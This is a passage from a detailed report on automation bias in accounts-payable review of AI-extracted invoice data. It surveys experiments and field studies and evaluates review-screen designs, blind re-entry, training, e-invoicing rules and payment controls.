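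Experience also affected which jobs accountants gave to the AI. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post that quotes the paper at length, reports that accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals (costs or income recorded before any money changes hands). These figures measure how much accountants used the AI, not how often they overrode a doubtful suggestion.

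Clerks who override more suggestions are also not necessarily more accurate. Suppose the software proposes codes for 100 invoice lines, each with a well-calibrated score of 60%. A clerk who accepts them all gets 60 right. If two other clerks ignore the suggestions and choose every code themselves, one who knows the company's rules well might get 80 right, and one who doesn't might get 50. Both would override many suggestions, so they would look similarly vigilant in a log of overrides. Stepping in when scores are low also doesn't help with an error like Calder's due date, which scored 96%.

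Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't, and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week. AI use was also associated with a 12% increase in the number of accounts in the ledger, which makes reports more detailed, as when a firm splits a broad payroll category into bonuses and benefits. But the number of accounts can rise whether or not the codes are right. If the software mistakenly split Calder's cartons evenly between packaging materials and warehouse supplies, the ledger would look more detailed.

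Choi and Xie point out in their study's public registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), that the firms had chosen to use AI. A well-run firm might adopt new software early and also close its books quickly. The comparison by experience has a similar weakness, since senior accountants may handle different clients and transactions from junior ones.

The registered experiment was therefore designed to assign accountants at random to work with or without AI. In a pilot, the accountants with AI finished faster and categorised transactions more accurately than those without it. This is better evidence that the software helps, because the participants did not choose their group. But it doesn't rule out automation bias, because the students in Skitka's flight simulator showed that bias while doing better overall.

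### What bookkeepers' corrections can reveal

Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, analysed a much larger set of reviews. Both work for Docyt, whose software suggests a transaction type, vendor, account and payment processor for a bookkeeper to confirm or correct. Over six months, 483 bookkeepers reviewed 541,621 transactions for 1,184 businesses. They confirmed 71% of the software's predictions unchanged and corrected the rest.

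These bookkeepers did not accept all of the software's output. But it needed so many corrections that they were constantly reminded it could be wrong. An AP clerk with better software would be reminded less often.

Sinha and Pandey counted a correction as good if no other reviewer later overturned it, and about 98% of corrections met this standard. It cannot detect undercorrection, because a bookkeeper who confirms a wrong account code makes no correction to overturn.

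They also report a striking contrast between two groups who rarely reversed their own decisions. In the "expert" group, 99.2% of corrections stood, compared with 5.2% in the "overconfident" group. Part of this gap follows from the method, since the researchers sorted people into the groups by how many of their corrections stood. (They treated each pairing of a bookkeeper and a client separately, which gave 1,211 expert pairings and 577 overconfident ones.)

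The overconfident group cannot have made many corrections. If bookkeepers made about 157,000 corrections and others overturned 1.6% of them, roughly 2,500 were overturned in the whole system. Even if all of those came from the 577 overconfident pairings, they would average fewer than five corrections each in six months. These bookkeepers therefore do not appear to have repeatedly imposed bad corrections.

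Sinha and Pandey also built an expertise score from behaviour alone, and it ranked the overconfident group above the experts. They present this as a warning about such scores. Reviewers scored higher if they rarely reversed themselves and made long runs of the same decision. The warning is useful to AP departments because a clerk who accepted every field on every invoice would score perfectly on both measures.

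In a simulation, the researchers retrained the software without the reviews of people who almost never corrected it. The share of predictions confirmed by bookkeepers changed by only 0.31 percentage points. The company had paid for those reviews, but the software had learned almost nothing from them.

### Whether it matters that a machine did the work

Neither field study shows whether people would have checked more carefully if a colleague had made the suggestions. Two experiments tested this by giving everyone the same flawed work and changing only its supposed source.

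In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out a fair mark. The 5 was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2.

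| Average distance from the fair mark | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed mark too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Proposed mark too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less fully when they thought it came from an AI. The paper's main result is a 22% larger gap, based on an estimate of 0.30 points after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Without that adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

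The source of the mark explains only a small part of the teachers' errors. A teacher who left the harsh mark of 5 unchanged would have been three points from the fair mark. When the harsh mark carried a colleague's name, the average teacher was still 1.38 points away, nearly half of that gap, despite having the list of correct answers. No group marked the work without a proposed mark, so some of the remaining difference may reflect teachers' own views about what the work deserved.

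For the lenient mark, the difference between an AI and a colleague was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41 points), but it could be as large as the effect for harsh marks. However, Goulas and colleagues report that the two effects differed significantly when they analysed both versions together.

The researchers suggest that teachers defer to a harsh AI because it seems more competent, but the evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the human marker in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the AI label raised their opinion of the marker's ability. They also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying their choices. The difference between harsh and lenient marks may not carry over to accounts payable, because an invoice total that is too high is not a harsh judgement of anyone's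 work.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) reports an experiment closer to office work. Finance managers checked budget documents and human resources managers checked job descriptions, all with planted errors. Each manager had 20 minutes for five documents. The managers read that the drafts came from either an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

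The 813 managers in the analysis caught about 41% of the errors in drafts described as a tool's work, and almost exactly the same share under the other two descriptions. The estimated difference between the AI tool and human employee groups is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about four percentage points either way. About a fifth of the managers in the AI tool group could not correctly name the source afterwards, which would have diluted any effect. Even so, the result is evidence against a large effect of machine authorship on this kind of checking.

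Describing the AI as an employee instead of a tool had more effect on managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, as 23% of managers in an earlier survey said theirs did. When these managers thought the drafts came from an AI employee, their detection rate fell from 37% to about 30%. The share who asked for another reviewer rose from 50% to about 72%, although asking could cost them money. They also assigned themselves less of the responsibility for the documents. There were probably only about 60 of these managers in each group, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

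*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a published summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. It omits that this drop occurred only at companies that list AI on their organizational chart. Across all the managers, the framing made almost no difference to the number of errors found.

The subgroup result is still relevant to AP because some companies are starting to describe their payables software this way. The draft's example is an invoice agent named Heath Ledger, which has a job description and monthly performance reviews. A clerk who thinks of checking as supervising Heath may feel less responsible for a wrong due date than one who thinks of it as using a tool.

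### Reviewers with and without a suggestion

Two other experiments measured the effect of the suggestion itself by including people who worked without one.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied 66 law students reviewing debt collectors' requests for default judgments, in which a court rules for one side because the other has not responded. The students checked whether the filings met seven legal requirements, such as evidence for the date of the last payment. Half the students had an AI that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the supporting passages. As in invoice review, these students compared a proposed answer with a source document, but the filings averaged about 55 pages.

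Students with the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about 26% less time per requirement. The published results for each requirement imply the following totals:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) |
| Satisfied requirements wrongly rejected | About 11% | About 6% |

The AI helped students catch more defects and nearly halved their false alarms. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit, because the study counted any requirement a student had not finished within ten minutes as satisfied, and the students without AI were slower.

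Automation bias appeared on the questions the AI got wrong. Students with the AI caught most of its mistakes, but students without it did better on those questions. This affected only a few cases per requirement, and the gains on the other questions were much larger.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found a stronger effect on a task that called for more judgement. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to decide whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI was right 80% of the time. These are the error rates when participants saw either no AI answer or an answer without any explanation:

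| | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, but participant didn't see its answer | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI wrong, and participant saw its answer | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| AI right, but participant didn't see its answer | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI right, and participant saw its answer | 20.6% | 13.4% |

A wrong answer from the AI raised the error rate by 14 percentage points among tutors, to 66%, and by 22 points among online workers, to 75.5%. This increase defines automation bias, and it is much smaller than the total error rates. People were already getting more than half of these questions wrong, presumably because the AI's mistakes fell on the harder ones.

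The online workers deferred more to the AI, but they were more accurate overall (74.2% against 70.3% with the AI's answer alone) because most of the answers they followed were right. If the error rates in the table stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, the online workers would be more accurate whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time.

In AP, the choice between such reviewers should depend on the costs of missed errors and false alarms rather than on overall accuracy. Suppose each group reviewed 1,000 fields, 30 of them wrong, with the same error rates as before. The tutors would miss about 20 errors and the online workers about 23, but the tutors would also raise about 70 more false alarms. At the costs assumed earlier, the tutors' extra caution would cost slightly more than it saved on reference numbers but would be well worth it on bank accounts.

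People with AI did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven legal requirements, though the difference may be due to chance. In the tutoring study, people with AI did worse than the AI alone, possibly because the law students could check each recommendation against a quoted passage, while nothing on the page showed whether praise was effective. In that respect, checking an invoice total is more like the legal task, and checking an account code is more like the tutoring task.

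### Auditors who rely on AI too little

Auditors have shown the opposite tendency. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, gave auditors evidence that contradicted management's estimate of a figure in a company's accounts. The auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. An early version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, calls this algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice from a computer more heavily than the same advice from a person.

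How much auditors rely on AI depends partly on how the firm presents it. *Tell Me More?* found signs of algorithm aversion when auditors received a less detailed explanation of a specialist's methods and assumptions. Gies Business' *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025) describes experiments in which experienced auditors and people with business degrees judged the value of a patent. When the value was very uncertain, they relied more on an algorithm that learned from new data than on one that stayed fixed. The type of algorithm mattered much less when uncertainty was lower.

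Auditors' feelings about their own skills can also affect whether they rely on AI-supported advice. Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, reports two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Before working on an audit case, some wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest. Those who wrote about a strength were less likely to discount good advice that drew on AI. The researchers argue that auditors who feel weak in AI skills become defensive when their firm emphasises AI. Relying more on the advice was an improvement because the advice was sound, but the experiments don't show whether the exercise would also make people more willing to accept bad advice.

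These results seem to conflict with the evidence that people accept too many wrong values, but doing nothing has a different effect in each task. A clerk who does nothing keeps the software's due date, while an auditor who does nothing keeps management's estimate. To follow the AI, the auditor has to propose a change and perhaps argue with the client about it. In both cases, people may be reluctant to change the figure that is already there.

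That cannot be the whole explanation, because the human specialist also gave evidence for a change, and the auditors gave it more weight. An auditor has to defend an adjustment to a client who disagrees, which is probably easier with the support of a specialist who can answer questions. The finding about less detailed explanations fits this account. A clerk who corrects Calder's due date doesn't need that support, because the right date is printed on the invoice.

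The same clerk could trust the software too much in one part of the job and too little in another. Suppose the software enters the wrong due date and also warns that a supplier's bank account has changed. The clerk might accept the date because it is already filled in, but dismiss the warning because the invoice looks normal and checking means calling the supplier. No published experiment appears to have tested both responses in the same people.

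People may also rely on software more when they have no clear standard to check it against. Commerford and colleagues found that auditors discounted the AI's evidence most when management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs. Among the Greek teachers, those in the humanities deferred to the harsh AI mark, while science and mathematics teachers showed no clear effect. If this pattern holds in AP, clerks will defer more over account codes than over totals, but this inference is tentative because the tasks studied were very different.

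### Experience, expertise and attitude

Choi and Xie's study of accountants is the main evidence that experience makes people less deferential. Among the Greek teachers, years of teaching made no significant difference to the effect of the AI label. Sinha and Pandey found that 98.6% of corrections stood in a bookkeeper's first week, and that the share stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% throughout. They conclude that good judgement is a stable trait, not learned on the job. But they measured time with a particular client, so a bookkeeper with 20 years' experience would count as new on taking over another company's books. Nearly every correction also stood from the start, which left little room for improvement.

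These results may differ because experience helps people respond to a warning. Choi and Xie's accountants could see when the software was unsure, and the senior ones seem to have used that information better. The teachers saw no confidence score. On Calder's invoice, an experienced clerk might handle the smudged purchase order number, which scored 62%, better than a new clerk would, but be no more likely to question the due date.

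Experience is also of limited use without time to apply it. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court that supplied Worledge and colleagues' cases spend an average of about four minutes on each and have to check more than a dozen requirements. In a sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to prevent a default judgment, and the court had granted all six. The law students without AI were new to the work, but they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and they rejected 73% of the cases with such defects.

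Expertise is harder to judge because job titles are a poor measure of it. Chen and colleagues' tutors deferred less than the online workers, but they were no more accurate without AI (69.6% against 71.4%). Their professional training may have made them more confident in their answers without making them more accurate. An AP department could likewise be wrong to assume that the clerk who overrides the software most often knows the most.

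Findings on attitudes to technology are more consistent. Three results suggest that people who are comfortable with the technology accept more of its output, whether it is right or wrong. Teachers who rated their technological skills highly deferred more to the harsh AI mark, while those with lower ratings showed no clear effect. Auditors who felt less sure of their AI skills tended to discount good advice. In the emissions-table experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more wrong values but also rejected more right ones.

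Worrying about errors may not be enough to change how people review. In Choi and Xie's survey, 62% of accountants were concerned about mistakes in AI-generated reporting, but the accountants they observed still tended to follow uncertain suggestions.

The evidence on age is conflicting. Teachers under 51 deferred to the harsh AI mark, while older teachers showed no clear effect. But the tutors were on average 17 years younger than the online workers and deferred less. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the differences between their subgroups are uncertain, and the tutors differed from the online workers in much more than age. Neither study gives a company good reason to choose its invoice reviewers by age.

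## Changes to the review screen and procedure

A company can change what clerks see on the review screen, or make them read the invoice before they see the software's answer. In the experiment closest to invoice review, people caught about twice as many wrong values when the screen showed passages from the source as when it showed an AI's explanation. No published study appears to have tested such changes on accounts-payable clerks. The developers of several new document-review systems measured speed or users' reactions but not missed errors.

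### Evidence without a verdict

A screen that showed only evidence would leave the due date on the Calder invoice blank and display the two places where the invoice mentions a date in April: 2 April in the payment terms and 20 April in the footer. The clerk would have no proposed value to defer to and would have to use the words around each date to choose between them.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this idea on fact-checking. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Each group saw different parts of this work. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, which resemble the invoices that go to a clerk because of low confidence scores.

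People who saw only the assistant's search results and quotations were correct 79.3% of the time when its verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people with no help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Also showing people the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but pushed it significantly below the unaided level when the verdict was wrong.

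The benefit of evidence disappeared with practice. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult ones. Showing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, now made people less accurate than they were with no help. Clerks who review invoices all day are more like the practised group, and they need less help finding evidence because it is on the page in front of them.

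Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, studied a task closer to invoice review. They asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five fields, such as the location of the study and its main finding, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third had an AI's explanation of the answer.

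| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Overcorrection | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |

The detection and overcorrection rates can be calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates in the paper. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because the people with explanations made up for many of their missed errors by rejecting hardly any correct answers.

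The experiment was a harsh test of explanations. The researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected anyway, and participants thought a second AI was checking the answers. A model free to disagree might mislead people less often. But an earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found that ChatGPT's explanations of factual claims could also mislead people. When the explanation was wrong, people judged only 35% of claims correctly, compared with 49% with no evidence and 54% with retrieved passages.

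The type of field may matter too. Irons and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the three groups for short, single answers such as a location. Explanations were most harmful when the answer was a list or a summary. Most invoice fields are short, so an explanation may be more harmful beside an account code than beside a total.

Showing selected passages saved time because the articles were long. Most invoices are only a page or two, so a company can show the whole document and avoid the risk that a passage omits the payment terms.

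### Two candidate answers

The screen could show 2 April and 20 April as two buttons, with neither selected. The clerk would have to choose, and would see from the disagreement that the date needed checking. The second date could come from another model. In the OCBC study, one model took a date from the footer while the other read the correct one, so this screen would have shown the clerk both dates.

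Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a version of this in which GPT-5-mini gave its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The researchers showed these answers only when the model had low confidence. The questions were much harder than reading an invoice and included graduate-level science, long reading passages and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone.

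People adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model's main answer was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly better than chance at deciding when to follow it. Those who adopted a suggestion when the main answer was wrong were correct 22.0% of the time, presumably because the second candidate was sometimes right. Those who rejected the suggestions were correct 28.9% of the time.

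These adoption rates look like strong automation bias, but the comparison with unaided people is less worrying:

| Accuracy | No help | Two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Model's main answer right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's main answer wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The gain in the second row was not statistically significant. The candidates helped when the model was right and, on average, did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Many people who adopted a wrong suggestion would probably have got the question wrong anyway.

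Xu and colleagues also found that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. An invoice screen could counter this by listing the candidates in the order they appear on the page, or in random order, instead of putting the software's top-ranked candidate first. The screen would also need a "neither" button, since both candidates can be wrong.

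The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for instance by narrowing a long text to one hypothesis. Two dates on an invoice should be easy to check if each links to its place on the page. Two totals can be harder to tell apart, so the screen could mark the digits that differ, such as the 8 in 4,800.00 and the 3 in 4,300.00. The review platform in *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) does this for data extracted from historical documents.

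That project accepted a field without review when its systems agreed, and final reviewers corrected about 7% of the 13,595 fields. The researchers checked 60 of the accepted fields and found no errors. This is encouraging, but a sample of 60 with no errors is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 5%. If two models make the same mistake, the screen has no alternative value to show the clerk.

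### Links from each value to the page

Linking each extracted value to its place on the invoice saves the clerk from searching for it. Making a check easier can also make people more willing to do it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

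As with Calder's due date, the link may lead to the wrong place. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) measured how people respond to such links. They gave 63 students AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with a two-minute limit for each. Half the answers were wrong. For some students, coloured highlights connected facts in the answer to the same facts in the question.

| | No highlights | Highlights |
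|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72.2% | 54.8% |

The highlights made students faster but much worse at catching errors, probably because an answer with visible sources looked better supported. If clerks had the same detection rates and 30 of 1,000 fields were wrong, they would miss about 14 errors with highlights and 8 without. The students were checking chains of reasoning, where the conclusion could be wrong even if every highlighted fact was accurate. A misread total is easier to spot once the clerk looks at the printed total. Calder's due date is closer to the students' problem, because the highlighted text is accurate but doesn't support the answer.

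Several document-review systems published in 2026 offer such links, but their developers mostly tested other things:

- *EviSearch* (2026) extracts data from reports of clinical trials. It could highlight a region of the page for 99.1% of the values it accepted, but the highlight contained every number in the value for only 73% of numeric values. For another 9% it contained some of them, and the rest were not printed on the cited page at all. This measures where the highlights fall but not whether reviewers catch more errors.
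- *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) asked eight people to rate how useful the source passages were. One said that highlighting sentences within a long passage helped a lot. Useful passages may help people catch errors, but the ratings don't show that they did.
- *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes a screen that shows how closely each value matches text in the source. This could expose an invented invoice number. It would give Calder's due date a perfect match, because "20 April" does appear on the page.

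Linking an extracted value to its source on the invoice may be most useful when the match is missing or partial. If a model adds up the line items and returns the sum as if it were a printed total, there is nothing on the page to highlight. The screen should clearly show that the match is missing instead of linking to the nearest similar number.

In addition to the location, Lonkar proposes showing the exact printed text beside each value, along with any rule the software used to convert it, the row or column it came from, and the results of automatic checks. The reviewer could also escalate a doubt instead of having to accept or correct the value. For Calder's due date, showing the surrounding words would put the price offer directly beside the date. The proposal is theoretical, and Lonkar reports no test with reviewers.

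*EndoExtract*, the system for ultrasound reports, raises a different problem. Its designers watched two research assistants work and found that the assistants trusted numbers, such as measurements, but doubted descriptions that required interpretation. The system therefore requires users to review only five interpretive fields. Users can open and edit the more than 150 numerical fields, but they do not have to review them.

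That choice would be risky for payments, where the equivalent would be to make clerks check the account code but accept the total, invoice number and bank account without review. In ReceiptBench, models got the invoice number wrong more often than any other field, and an error in the bank account can send the whole payment to the wrong place. The assistants' trust is also weak evidence that the numbers were right, because the designers did not compare it with the software's error rate. A company should decide which fields to review from measured accuracy and the cost of a mistake.

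### Answering before seeing the software's value

With blind re-entry, the clerk types a few critical values without seeing what the software extracted. On Calder's invoice, these could be the bank account, total and invoice number. The screen would show the invoice with those three boxes empty and no highlights, since a highlight would lead the clerk to the place the software had read. The computer would compare the clerk's entries with the extracted values and send any mismatch to a second person.

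This is double entry, with the software making the first entry. In the experiments with students, double entry consistently left fewer errors than visual checking, but nobody appears to have tested it on data extracted from invoices by a modern model.

Some researchers already use a similar procedure for scientific data. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people first extracted results from papers, and GPT-4 then checked their entries against the source. A person resolved any disagreements. The researchers chose this order to avoid automation bias, but did not compare it with the reverse order. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for literature reviews, calls for two people to extract data independently and suggests that an AI tool might replace one of them.

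Typing every field again would give up much of the time the software saves. Mesabah, Elhosary and colleagues (2026), in *GAIDA*, timed one person marking and transcribing the text on retail receipts. The person took 8 minutes 49 seconds per receipt by hand and 1 minute 41 seconds when correcting software output. The person could see the right answers while working, so the study measured effort and not error rates. Much of the time saved also came from not having to draw a box around each piece of text.

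Re-entering three fields would take much less time. If it took 15 seconds per document, reviewing a flagged document in Gosmar and Zenezini's system would take 60 seconds instead of 45, still half the time of manual processing. But only 15 of every 100 documents there reach a reviewer, and reviewing those takes about 11 minutes. Re-entering the three fields on all 100 would add 25 minutes, for a total of 36, compared with 200 minutes by hand. A company could limit the extra work to new suppliers and large payments.

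Clerks would also make typing errors. If they mistyped 3.5% of numbers, the rate Thimbleby and colleagues estimated, about one invoice in ten would have a false mismatch in at least one of the three fields. International bank account numbers (IBANs) contain check digits, which let the computer catch nearly all typing errors in that field immediately.

Blind re-entry would not catch the problem with Calder's bank account, because the software copied the number correctly. The computer also has to compare the entry with the account on Calder's earlier invoices. If they differ, someone should call the supplier on a phone number the company already has, because the number on a fraudulent invoice may also be fraudulent.

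### Cognitive forcing and the risk of empty routine

Blind re-entry is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three forms of it with 199 people who had to choose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. One group answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answers. Another had to wait for the suggestion, and a third saw it only on request.

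Together, the three methods reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off and warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance. A clerk would also face these interruptions hundreds of times a day, for much longer than an experiment lasts.

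Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology reviewers estimated a tumour measurement both on their own and with an AI's help. Their assisted estimates moved towards the AI's prediction, which counted for nearly as much as their independent estimates.

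If a clerk's entry differs from the software's, the screen should send someone back to the invoice instead of just asking whether the clerk wants to change the entry. Moving partway towards advice can be sensible when both answers are uncertain estimates, but if one due date is 2 April and the other is 20 April, the correct date is not halfway between them.

The strongest practical objection to compulsory checks is that they become a formality. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants record their own estimate before seeing an AI's, then check the AI's sources and document a conclusion. They acknowledge that mandatory verification can take up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. They have not tested whether the procedure improves accountants' judgement.

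The objection is more serious for tick-box confirmations than for blind re-entry. A clerk can tick "I have checked the bank account" without looking at the invoice, but has to find the account number somewhere to type it when the review screen hides it. Blind re-entry can still fail if the clerk copies the number from an earlier payment or another screen. Limiting re-entry to a few fields should make clerks less inclined to take such shortcuts.

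### Training, warnings and accountability

Training people about automation bias may help with one of its two kinds of error. In a flight-simulator study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues found that such training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. If the same is true of clerks, training could make them more likely to question the due date of 20 April but no more likely to notice a new bank account that had no warning beside it. They also found that two people working together were no better than one at avoiding either kind of error.

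*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public used an AI's advice on an identification task. On easy trials where the advice was wrong, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjusting for differences such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. Military training could be the reason, but the academy also selects its cadets, and they may have taken the task more seriously. A company cannot conclude from this result that a training course would have the same effect on its clerks.

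General warnings seem to have little effect. Jain and colleagues told people in several places that the assistant's work could be misleading and its verdict wrong, yet people still relied too heavily on the verdict when it came with reasoning. The study had no group without warnings, so the warnings may have helped a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. For clerks, this could mean showing them real mistakes from their own software, such as dates taken from footers, instead of telling them that AI can be wrong.

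The evidence for accountability is somewhat better. In another simulator experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An AP department could apply this by having someone recheck a sample of each clerk's accepted invoices and discuss any missed errors with the clerk.

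*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also suggests that having a stake in the result matters. Studies in which experts did tasks from their own jobs found little or no automation bias, while most studies that did find it used online workers or unfamiliar tasks. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. But the experts also knew more about their tasks, and in the emissions-table experiment a small bonus for accuracy made no difference.

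### Electronic invoices

A structured electronic invoice, unlike a PDF sent by email, removes the extraction step because the supplier's system writes each value into a labelled field in a data file. If Calder's system records the due date as 2 April, the buyer's system will too.

EU law increasingly requires this format. Directive 2014/55/EU requires public authorities to accept electronic invoices that follow a common European standard. Directive (EU) 2025/516 extends the requirement to sales between businesses in different member states from 1 July 2030. Italy has required most businesses to send electronic invoices for domestic sales since 2019, and Germany has required businesses to be able to receive them since January 2025.

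The European standard also includes arithmetic rules. Calder's second invoice, which contained a 10.00 overcharge, would fail them because no model would have changed the delivery charge to make the figures add up.

The supplier can still enter the wrong price, bill for goods it never delivered, send the same invoice twice or leave out the purchase order number. A criminal can put a fraudulent bank account in a valid file. The buyer still needs to do the three-way match, check for duplicates and compare the bank details on the invoice with the supplier's known details.

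Some electronic invoices combine a structured data file with a PDF, and the two can differ. Under guidance that the German finance ministry issued in October 2024, the data file takes precedence. A clerk who checks only the PDF could therefore approve one amount while the system pays another. The software should compare the PDF with the data file or generate the clerk's view from the data file.

Clerks would also still have to review the account codes that software suggests.

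## How many errors reach payment, and how to measure it

No published figure shows how many extraction errors end up in payments. Auditors count duplicate and wrong payments, but they rarely record whether the supplier, the software or the clerk made the original mistake. A company can still estimate the number from its own error rates, and it can test its clerks by planting known errors in the data they review.

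The audit figures come from real supplier payments, so they are close to AP work, but none of them isolates the errors clerks miss when reviewing extracted data.

### What later controls can catch

After the clerk's review, an invoice may go through a three-way match, a search for duplicates, a comparison of its bank details with the supplier's record, and approval by a second person. The first three checks compare the invoice with another record, so they catch an error only if it makes the two differ.

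| Error on a Calder invoice | Control that could catch it | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Carton price of 20.00 read as 26.00 | Three-way match | The invoice has no purchase order |
| Second copy of invoice 10482 | Duplicate search | The software read a different number on the second copy |
| New bank account | Comparison with the supplier's record | Someone has already changed the record |
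| Cartons coded to warehouse supplies | Second approval | The manager looks only at the amount and the delivery |
| Due date of 20 April instead of 2 April | Usually none | – |

Small price errors can pass the match even when an invoice has a purchase order. With a 2% tolerance, a carton price of 20.30 instead of 20.00 would pass and cost the buyer an extra 60.00 on 200 cartons, before tax. Bills for rent, electricity or legal advice often have no purchase order to match against.

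A search for duplicates by supplier and amount would find the second copy of an invoice even if the software misread the invoice number, but it would also flag legitimate recurring payments such as monthly rent.

A company could catch the error in Calder's due date by storing each supplier's payment terms. If Calder allows 30 days, an invoice dated 3 March is due on 2 April, and the system could flag any other date. This works only if someone entered the terms correctly.

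The supplier, Calder, may notice errors that get past all these controls. It will probably complain if the payment is late or too small, but it has less reason to call about an early payment, and it may not notice that the buyer has paid twice. Supplier complaints are therefore a poor way to count overpayments.

### Why a second approver may add little

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a *Financial Times* report carried by the Irish Times, a sanctions filter had blocked four transactions totalling $280, and they stayed stuck in the system after the bank cleared them. A payments employee then entered them by hand on a rarely used backup screen without deleting the 15 zeros already in the amount field.

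A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, also missed the error. *Citigroup credits client's account with $81tn in 'fat finger' mistake* (Katanich, 2025) describes the pre-filled zeros and the two employees the same way, citing the *Financial Times*. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after it posted, and the bank reversed the transaction several hours later.

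No money left Citigroup. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) quotes a statement to *Fortune* in which the bank said that it could not have executed a payment of that size and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving.

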